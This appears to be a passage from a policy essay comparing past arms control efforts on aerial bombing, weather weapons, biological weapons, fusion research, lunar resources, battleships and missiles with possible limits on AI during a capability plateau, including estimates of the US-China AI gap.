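Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague in 1899, at Russia's invitation, to discuss limits on weapons. In its programme, Russia suggested banning bombs dropped from balloons. Armies had made little use of balloons by then, according to a Red Cross note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, although people were already speculating about what aircraft might do in future wars. Balloons drifted with the wind, and their crews could hardly aim.

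Governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but their delegates still limited it to five years. William Crozier, an American army captain, had argued that aircraft might one day be accurate enough to shorten wars. Before the ban expired in September 1905, Ferdinand von Zeppelin flew his first airship and the Wright brothers flew their first aeroplane.

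At the second Hague conference in 1907, Belgium proposed renewing the ban. According to *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, 30 powers supported the proposal, nine abstained and five voted against. The opponents included Russia, which had proposed the original ban, and France. Germany would agree only if everyone else did. According to the Red Cross note on the 1907 declaration, also on lagen.nu, progress in flight had made the great powers more cautious. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewal. The declaration was to last until a third conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

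In November 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey, an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told parliament that month that Turkey had signed the 1907 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from the air and Italy had not (Hansard, 1911). Since the declaration bound its parties only towards each other, Italy had broken no promise. Germany, which had also stayed out, began bombing British towns from airships in 1915.

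The great powers understood the wording of the ban on aerial bombing well enough and declined to renew it. The text covered balloons and any similar new method, which was broad enough to include aeroplanes, so careless drafting does not explain the ban's failure. The 1899 conference's ban on poison gas did have a loophole. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that the ban covered gas fired in projectiles, and Germany released its chlorine from canisters.

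Governments could not agree on a replacement after the war either. Christopher Ford, who had recently been the most senior American arms control official, describes the League of Nations talks of 1926–27 in a speech, *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (Ford, 2021). Delegates argued over whether to measure an air force by engine power, lifting capacity or personnel, and each government preferred the measure that suited its own air force. This problem had not come up in 1899, when there was hardly any air power to measure. Delegates also disagreed about civil aircraft, which an air force could convert.

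### Weather weapons

At the end of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann and other leading scientists met in Princeton and agreed that people might be able to change the weather deliberately. *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes the military funding that followed and the hope that a drought could ruin Soviet harvests.

Attempts to modify the weather had poor results. In October 1947 General Electric and the US military dropped dry ice into a hurricane off Florida to weaken it. The hurricane turned inland and hit Savannah. Air currents had steered it there, but Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate who led the project, publicly claimed credit, and victims threatened to sue. From 1962 to 1983 Project Stormfury seeded clouds around the eyes of hurricanes to try to slow their winds. The Air Force also seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and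 Cambodia between 1967 and 1972 to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes.

Historian James Fleming told Fortune (2024) that humans have nowhere near the technology to control the weather. *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (Fleming, 2006) describes two earlier cycles of promise and hype, the first beginning with an 1830s proposal for making rain. In Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, a cloud physicist who worked in the field in the 1960s recalls that the experiments "were not proven statistically to be successful".

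In *Can they control the weather?*, Canfil (2024) uses declassified American records to argue that the United States gave up weather weapons because it feared they would fall into the wrong hands, not because they were impossible. In 1971 President Nixon's team thought that rainmaking was available or nearly so, and predicted that there would be a way to use hurricanes in war by the end of the decade. The White House believed it was ahead of the Soviet Union, but by late 1972 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet programme was six times larger than the American one and that Soviet knowledge was at least equal. It estimated that the Soviet Union trailed only in hurricane modification, by five to seven years.

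The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and 78 countries have joined. Canfil thinks American officials' doubts that they could stay ahead in weather warfare explain the treaty better than the public scandal over its use in Vietnam does. The White House first responded to the scandal by seeking ten times as much money for further experiments. Once officials doubted that they could stay ahead, they had to choose between a much bigger programme of uncertain value and a deal. The Soviet Union probably had the same worry. American negotiators made sure that the treaty left room for rainmaking and fog control, which their forces were already good at.

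The rivals therefore signed this treaty because each feared the other would succeed, not because the technology had disappointed them. Uncertainty about the technology did help, since neither side had a working weapon yet, and abandoning research is easier than scrapping a weapon that commanders rely on.

Weather control has never advanced enough to test the convention. *Fact check*, from the US weather agency NOAA, states that no technology can create, strengthen or steer a hurricane. Canfil suggests that the treaty itself may be one reason weather control is still so primitive. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the treaty allowed peaceful research and Stormfury continued for six more years. Its scientists found that hurricanes contain too little of the supercooled water that seeding needs, and that their eyes often change in the hoped-for way without seeding. There are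 also signs that the convention would come under strain if the science improved. The American magazine Cabinet (2001) reports that when Air Force analysts became interested in the weather again in the mid-1990s, they interpreted the treaty's threshold for themselves.

### Why governments usually negotiate late

The weather convention is unusual because most arms control concerns weapons that at least one side already has. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026) argues that governments' inability to foresee what a technology will do only partly explains this pattern, since governments have sometimes acted early.

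Canfil argues that secrecy makes early bans unappealing. A government that leads in a new technology hides its work so that others can't copy it. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how close they are. By the time it learns that a rival is catching up fast, the technology usually exists or is already in service, and the leader is caught in a competition it can't win. On this theory, an early ban appeals only to an unusually far-sighted government that suspects its lead will be short.

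As a made-up example, suppose the leading country gains 6 from developing a weapon if its rival is years behind, but loses 4, in money and danger, if the rival is close enough to match it quickly. A joint ban is worth 0.

| Leader's estimate of the chance that its rival is close | Value of developing the weapon | Leader's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | Develop |
| 30% | 3 | Develop |
| 50% | 1 | Develop |
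| 60% | 0 | Indifferent |
| 80% | −2 | Ban |

If secrecy keeps the leader's estimate at 30% when the rival is in fact close, the leader goes ahead and later regrets it. American officials revised their estimate in 1972, while the weapons were still experimental, which made the weather convention possible.

A plateau could also raise the leader's estimate of the chance that its rival has drawn close, because the rival has had time to catch up. Suppose the estimate starts at 30%, and a rival that is still behind has a one in five chance of drawing close in each year of the plateau. The leader's estimate is 55% after two years and 64% after three, which is high enough for it to prefer a ban. Canfil's theory therefore gives the leader a reason to negotiate during a plateau even if it doesn't fear the technology. The follower's interests may differ. In an earlier version of the theory, described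 in the announcement for the Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow* seminar at Harvard, adversaries who learn to unlock a technology's benefits may be reluctant to return to negotiations.

Canfil tests the theory on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and adds new data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or their launchers on the ocean floor beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast. It is hard to say how much the fear of a short lead contributed to that treaty. Both superpowers already had missile submarines, which could move and were harder to find than fixed launchers, so a simpler explanation is that neither wanted seabed launchers much.

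The seminar announcement also describes anticipatory bans as far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested. This is in slight tension with a theory of why governments wait, but both can be true if early bans are numerous and still a minority of arms control agreements. The total is small, since Vaynman finds that agreements of all kinds are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

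### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, since a change of wind could carry a disease back to the attacker, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, however, had infected animals across a wide area, and some advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This put the United States in a position like that of Canfil's leader who expects to lose the lead.

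Armies had a low opinion of biological weapons, which made a treaty easy. Britain suggested dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Governments had also forbidden poison in war since ancient times, and Scharre and Lamberth think such long-standing prohibitions help later bans. The convention has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

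In 1973 American biologists showed how to move genes from one organism to another. Around the same time, Soviet leaders set up a large secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom tried to create strains that resisted antibiotics. Defectors later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. According to Ford, Russia still has an illegal programme, and the United States put sanctions on three Russian research institutes over it in 2020.

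The wording of the convention held up well. It covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so engineered microbes fell under it from the start. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues more generally that international law can be resilient to new technology, and that trying to remove every ambiguity can make the law harder to apply to new inventions. A precise list of the germs that worried people in 1972 would have become outdated. But good wording did not help anyone find out what was happening inside Soviet laboratories.

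Governments later tried to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. After six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. By then biotechnology was a valuable industry. Inspections would have been politically easier in 1972, because there was much less to inspect, but nobody insisted on them, partly because the weapons seemed to matter so little.

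Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* includes biological weapons among the pre-emptive bans that succeeded. Most countries have kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, and no army has used such weapons on a large scale since. But the biggest violator was a superpower, the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme as the science advanced. This suggests that rivals might not honour an unverified limit on AI after a plateau ended.

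### Fusion research

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, powers the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists each tried in secret to control it in a reactor. They hoped for cheap electricity and a source of neutrons that could make bomb material. But the hot gas kept escaping from the magnetic fields meant to hold it.

In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov startled a British audience at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, by lecturing openly on Soviet fusion research. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine, ZETA, had probably produced fusion, but they withdrew the claim a few months later. That September, at a UN conference in Geneva, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union published most of their research on magnetic fusion, which was easy to share once each side saw that it had little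 worth hiding. They had tried similar ideas and met similar difficulties.

Fusion research then stayed open even after a real advance. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported far higher temperatures than anyone else had achieved, using a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Many Western physicists doubted the result. The Soviet institute invited a British team to Moscow, and in 1969 the team measured the gas with its own laser equipment and confirmed the result. Princeton rebuilt its main machine as a tokamak within about a year. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev backed a joint project that became ITER, the reactor that seven partners, including the United States, Russia and China, are building in France.

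Magnetic fusion is the most successful of these cases, largely because it had little military value. The reactors were decades from being useful, so a rival gained little by learning how to build one. Laser fusion compresses a tiny fuel pellet in a way that resembles a bomb, and the United States kept much of that research secret until the 1990s. Progress in both fields was slow, but only laser fusion research was useful for making weapons.

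Cooperation on fusion did not require anyone to stop their own work, so there was no promise to break. The equivalent for AI would be joint safety research or a shared laboratory, which might well survive the end of a plateau but would not limit what anyone built. Private investors have since put billions of dollars into fusion companies that have their own designs to protect, so openness may soon be harder to maintain than it was in 1968.

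### The Moon after the race

The Moon is a rare case where agreements made during a race can be compared with one made after it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, while both were rushing to land people on the Moon. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon and national claims to its territory, and it lets parties visit each other's installations there. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success of bans like these to a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, and to the low military value of what is forbidden.

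American astronauts last visited the Moon in 1972, and the last Soviet probe brought back soil in 1976. Diplomats finished the Moon Agreement in 1979. It calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to set up an international system for mining them when that is about to become feasible. Although nobody was mining the Moon yet, the United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. American campaigners for settling space lobbied against the treaty, arguing that it would discourage investment. It came into force in 1984 with only five parties. Membership later reached 18, then fell to 17 when Saudi Arabia withdrew.

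After the race to the Moon ended, few governments cared enough to join the Moon Agreement, and those that might one day mine the Moon didn't want to give up the option. Interest later revived, and in 2013 China made the first soft landing in 37 years. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed a different set of rules, the Artemis Accords, which accept the extraction of resources. More than 50 countries have now signed, including Saudi Arabia, which later left the Moon Agreement. China and Russia have not, so they and the signatories share no rules on mining beyond the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

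The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of a race, which counts against the idea that calm helps diplomacy. The Moon Agreement supports Leicht's worry that governments would lose interest during a plateau, but it also would have required much more of them. The 1967 treaty prohibited things that neither superpower badly wanted, while the Moon Agreement would have shared out future profits.

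| Case | Did disappointment make agreement easy? | Did it survive renewed progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | Yes | No; most great powers declined the renewal |
| Weather weapons, 1977 | Only partly; fear of a rival's lead mattered more | Untested |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | The ban remains, but the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
| Fusion research, 1958 | Yes, but it limited nothing | Yes, in 1968–69 |
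| Moon resources, 1979 | For the drafters, but few states joined | No; rival rules replaced it |

### Agreements about things of little value

Lamberth and Scharre conclude from a long list of historical cases that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. In their account, whether states want a limit depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising people think it is. Whether the limit then works depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and check each other's compliance, and how few states need to agree. It hardly matters whether an agreement is legally binding, because states restrain themselves mainly out of fear that others will respond in kind.

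Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states that have them will not give them up. Military value explains only part of the difference. Gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them slower and less accurate, yet most armies have renounced it. In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas.

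The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control would not agree to it, while states friendly enough to agree would no longer need it. Keith Payne restates this argument in a foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), written for a Washington institute that is sceptical of arms control. Michaela Dodge adds that authoritarian states have repeatedly broken agreements while the United States kept them.

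A good deal of history supports Gray. Ford notes that by the late 1930s the naval limits bound mainly powers that no longer feared each other, while Japan, Germany and Italy armed without restraint. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 recorded cuts that both sides had already decided to make. But the near absence of gas from Europe's battlefields in the Second World War is a strong counterexample, since few states have been as hostile to each other as Germany and the Soviet Union were in 1943. The superpowers also signed the treaties on space, the seabed and weather modification while they were adversaries. Gray's defenders can answer that those treaties limited little, or that relations had eased a bit each time. The second answer risks making the theory impossible to refute, because almost any signing can count as evidence of easier relations.

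Gray's paradox concerns hostility, and a plateau in AI would not make Washington and Beijing friendlier. At most, it might make AI matter less to their quarrel. But a plateau could produce a technical version of the paradox, in which governments agree to limits while the next advance looks remote and abandon them when it comes within reach, roughly as happened with aerial bombing.

### What carries over to AI

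Unlike all these technologies, AI is already useful. Nobody depended on bombs from balloons in 1899 or on weather weapons in 1977, whereas companies, armies and more than a billion people use AI. It would still be valuable if it stopped improving tomorrow. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states banning industrialisation, and by their reasoning governments would be very reluctant to restrict the systems they had.

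Those old technologies are better compared with the next generation of AI, which nobody would have during a plateau. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban weapons that armed forces don't yet rely on. A plateau would affect some of their conditions for arms control more than others, though these judgements are rough.

| Condition for success | Existing AI systems during a plateau | More capable AI systems that nobody has yet |
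|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Worse, as armed forces adopt them | Better, while an advance looks remote |
| A clear line between allowed and forbidden | Easier to draw, because the systems stop changing | Hard, because the next method is unknown |
| Few states needed | Worse, as more countries catch up | Better if the search needs enormous compute, worse if it needs one idea |
| Forces not yet dependent | Worse each year | Good |

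Lamberth and Scharre add that many armed forces expect AI to change everything, which makes them unwilling to restrict it, and that their expectations should become more realistic as they field actual systems. A plateau would give them time for that, but by then the systems would be part of their forces and harder to give up. For systems that work, that difficulty would probably outweigh the benefit of more realistic expectations.

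The balloon ban failed because it had a fixed expiry date, which let governments leave without breaking a promise just as aircraft became useful. A treaty signed during a plateau to limit the next generation of AI could fail the same way if it came up for renewal when progress resumed. To avoid this, the limits could continue unless the parties agreed to change them. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, but it is better to learn that during the plateau.

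Inspections also need to be included from the start. In 1972 governments left them out of the Biological Weapons Convention because the weapons seemed unimportant, and they never managed to add them later. Governments would be strongly tempted to do the same during an AI plateau. Exemptions need equal care, since a leading state will ask to keep whatever it already does well, as the United States did with rainmaking.

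Secrecy is weaker for AI than it was for weather weapons, because companies sell their systems and anyone can test them. A government can see roughly how close its rivals' public products are to its own, but not what their laboratories have held back. If Canfil is right that secrecy delays negotiation, AI powers have less reason to wait than the superpowers had.

The other difference is ownership. Private inventors and investors led early aviation, but in the other cases governments controlled the technology or paid for most of the work. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that decisions by frontier AI laboratories, such as whether to release a model, can now alter global security faster than states can design rules. A treaty between states would have to bind companies that had spent a great deal of their investors' money during a plateau trying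 to end it.

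## Whether rivals who draw level stop competing

A follower can catch up during a plateau by continuing to improve. While the leader is advancing, a country eight months behind has to improve just as fast to stay eight months behind. If the leader stalled, that country would draw level in eight months at its old pace, or in sixteen at half that pace. It also has advantages the leader lacked, because it knows which methods worked and can train its models on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation.

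A shortage of compute could keep the follower from drawing level. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest between the United States and China, cites an estimate that stricter controls on China's access to American compute would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty cites a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. If that trend continued, a rival with an eleventh of the compute would need about 2.2 years to match a system on which the leader had used all its compute. Even a large hardware gap might therefore stop mattering in a three-year plateau, though not in a one-year plateau.

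### Why a gap gets in the way of a freeze

A freeze on development preserves the gap that exists when it begins, so each side compares today's gap with the one it expects if the race continues. The numbers in this table are invented. I assume that each month of lead is worth one unit to the leading country and minus one unit to its rival, and that ending the race spares each side two units of expense and danger.

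| Position now | Expected without a freeze | Value of a freeze to A | Value of a freeze to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 8 months ahead | A moves 4 months further ahead | −2 | +6 | A refuses |
| A is 8 months ahead | B catches up | +10 | −6 | B refuses |
| Level | They stay level | +2 | +2 | Both sign |
| Level | Each expects to pull 4 months ahead | −2 | −2 | Both refuse |

During fast progress, a leader that expects to extend its lead refuses to stop. If it stalls and the follower starts catching up, the leader would gladly freeze, but the follower would rather wait a few months. Once they are level, both save by stopping, and neither gives up a position it holds or hopes for. The follower would sign earlier only if it thought the danger was very large (more than eight units in this example).

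Parity does not ease competition if each side expects to make the next breakthrough itself. It may also make a race worse. Roussel and colleagues found racing more likely between near equals, and equal capability leaves less time to respond after a breakout. Past rivalries give some idea of whether parity is more likely to ease competition or worsen it.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Britain had the biggest fleet, but under a building programme approved in 1916 the American fleet would have overtaken it in the 1920s. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, some of them unfinished. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February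 1922 stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years. It limited the total tonnages of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japan had agreed to less tonnage than Britain and the United States, which had agreed to equal limits. By the reasoning above, a follower should accept that only if it fears falling further behind, and Japan did. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, believed Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Tokyo had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its instructions to its delegates and knew it would settle for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific any further, which made an attack on Japan harder.

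*The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, sorts agreements by whether they aim at disarmament, stability or advantage. It treats the limits on battleships and bases as aimed at stability, because they favoured the defender, and the ratio imposed on Japan as aimed at advantage. It finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once. Rivals can therefore sometimes sign before they are level, if each gains something different.

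Competition moved to the types of ship that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 still allowed countries to build. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Few existing cruisers were that big, but the naval powers soon began building up to the limit. The treaty also let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. The two Japanese ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

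Even the two countries that were formally equal kept competing. At a 1927 conference in Geneva, Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of them small, to guard its trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted fewer, larger ships that could sail further. Both governments favoured equality in cruisers but could not agree on what it meant. The talks collapsed after six weeks, and in 1929 Congress approved 15 heavy cruisers. A 1930 treaty in London settled the quarrel by allowing the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones.

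Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. It then built *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the heaviest battleships ever built. So Japan did accept a freeze while it was behind, and the freeze lasted nearly 15 years, but resentment of its lower rank helped end the agreement.

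### Launchers and warheads, 1972

President Johnson proposed talks on long-range missiles in early 1967, when the Soviet Union had far fewer than the United States. Soviet leaders did not agree to talk until the middle of 1968, and their invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks further. By the time the talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had almost caught up in intercontinental missiles. The two countries signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. This fits the idea that a country that is behind will discuss limits only when it is nearly level.

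SALT I froze the number of launchers (missile silos and submarine tubes) for five years. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers, built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. Washington accepted this as rough parity because it had more bombers and led in multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets.

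Negotiators discussed banning MIRVs in 1970. The United States, which had begun test flights two years earlier, proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still allow tests. The American proposal would have kept the Soviet Union behind, while the Soviet proposal would have let it catch up. Each government rejected the other's proposal, and SALT I did not limit MIRVs.

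These are the Pentagon's approximate counts, from the time, of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, during the talks | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972, SALT I | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1979, SALT II | 9,200 | 5,000 |

The United States had the same 1,710 missile launchers in 1979 as in 1972, but about 3,500 more warheads. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads) in 1973 and doubled its warheads over the same seven years. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side in the arms talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like.

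Negotiators limited MIRVs once both sides had them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The US Senate had insisted on equality in any future treaty, so equal numbers were easier to defend at home. But the ceilings were high enough that neither side gave up much.

The longest-lasting part of SALT I was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side's missile defences to two sites and remained in force until 2002. Both governments expected defences to be expensive and easy to overwhelm with extra warheads. As with the 1996 test ban, the limit that held best was on something neither side valued much.

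### The computing race of the 1980s

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and could understand and translate ordinary language. American computer scientists warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with $600 million planned for the first five years. Its goals were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

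Both programmes produced useful research but missed their main goals. The American vehicle followed roads slowly and had trouble with shadows. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply from 1987, and by the early 1990s the agency had shifted its attention to fast general-purpose computers. The Japanese project built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted them. In 1992, after spending about $400 million, Japan offered the project's software free to anyone. No government had proposed a treaty on AI, and none was needed, because the expected gains had fallen so far that neither country cared much which of them led.

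Relations worsened in the part of the industry where Japan did draw level. By 1986 Japanese companies were selling more semiconductors than American companies were. That year the United States persuaded Japan to sign an agreement on chip prices and access to the Japanese market. In 1987, complaining that Japan had not kept the agreement, President Reagan put tariffs of 100% on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods. Fujitsu also dropped its plan to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild after objections in Washington. If catching up caused this much hostility between allies, it could cause more between the United States and China.

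The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes had sold very little when they stalled. Today's AI is already in wide use, so a plateau would look more like the chip market of 1986, when two strong competitors sold similar products, than like the end of those programmes.

### How far behind China is

The best recent estimates put China's leading models about eight months behind the American ones, and the gap may be growing. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

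Other figures suggest that the gap has almost gone. Stanford University's AI Index described it as "effectively closed" in April, when the best American model led by 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October the state-owned China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

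Two models can have similar scores on a saturated benchmark and still differ greatly in ability. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 100%. But DeepSeek V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 32% to 71% on hacking puzzles.

To combine such results, CAISI estimates how capable each model is and how hard each task is, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. On its scale, every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

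DeepSeek's own tests put its model only about two months behind. CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but it committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were private, so developers could not train on them. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

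Even when the gap between Chinese and American models is measured in months, its size depends on the method. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Comparing it with the next more capable American model gives a smaller gap than comparing it with the next less capable one, and a trend line gives something in between.

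The most recent figures show a wider gap. In early December the index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), notes that the firm made its tests harder in late October and that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. It now ranks twelfth, so part of the apparent change comes from the harder tests.

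祁, who works in the industry, nevertheless thinks the new tests are fairer, because they measure long software and research tasks. The article suggests that American companies may be widening their lead because they use their own AI to improve the next generation and have made their models harder to copy. A plateau would by definition remove the first advantage, at least for a while, but not the second.

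### The case for keeping a lead

Signs of parity have so far made American policy more competitive. According to an article in Lawfare, when DeepSeek's r1 seemed to match the best American models in early 2025, advocates of a race argued that because China could catch up, the United States had to race harder and further restrict China's access to advanced chips. In July 2026, as Chinese models again drew close, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the advances had increased pressure on American companies and left the direction of AI policy uncertain.

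Anthropic's paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To do so, they would have to act quickly to close loopholes in the export controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. Anthropic's main reason for wanting this lead is that the Chinese Communist Party could use the most advanced AI for automated repression, cyberattacks and war.

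Anthropic also argues that if Chinese companies were close behind, American ones would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts, but that the prospects for them are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

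The claim about pressure is plausible, and it agrees with the race models in which closely matched rivals cut corners. It also describes what might happen if a plateau brought the rivals level. The claim about talks has less support. The Soviet Union negotiated over missiles once it had nearly caught up, and Anthropic offers no historical case of a follower becoming more cooperative because it was far behind. Japan in 1922 is perhaps the nearest case, but Japan later withdrew. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from rules that held back Chinese competitors, although Amodei has since proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments too.

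A lead of 12 to 24 months would not survive a long plateau unless something held the follower back. China would close that gap in one to two years at its old pace, or in two to four years at half that pace. Export controls are the obvious way to slow it.

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, go further than Anthropic in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that China wants an agreement because it would cheat while American courts made American companies comply, and because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone down while it tried to speed up. They also think inspectors would have nothing stable to inspect, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign.

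Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States to deny China and its partners chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, without seeking anyone's agreement. Their paper cites estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that would leave two thirds to four fifths of the American advantage after a three-year plateau. According to a note in the paper, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the half-life estimates and the argument about inspection.

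Part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument weakens in a plateau. If American laboratories could not advance anyway, they would give up much less by agreeing to slow down, and once China had drawn level, it would gain no special advantage from slowing others. The argument about cheating would remain, and so would the political argument that the two governments want incompatible world orders. Dodge and Hochberg's remedy would also delay the parity that might make China willing to accept limits.

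### Chinese doubts about a stronger partner

The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), published five days before the Beijing summit, describes a very different Chinese attitude. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the magazine that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. Stronger powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the nineteenth century, and officials remain wary of deals that might slow the country's development or keep it in a second tier.

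Zhao's account seems to contradict Dodge and Hochberg, who say that China strongly prefers arms control. The difference probably lies in the kind of agreement, since a follower has good reason to like rules that would narrow the gap and dislike rules that would preserve it. According to The Economist, Chinese diplomats support a UN body on AI, ask the West to share technology with poorer countries and have floated a pause. But at detailed talks with American officials in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on chips.

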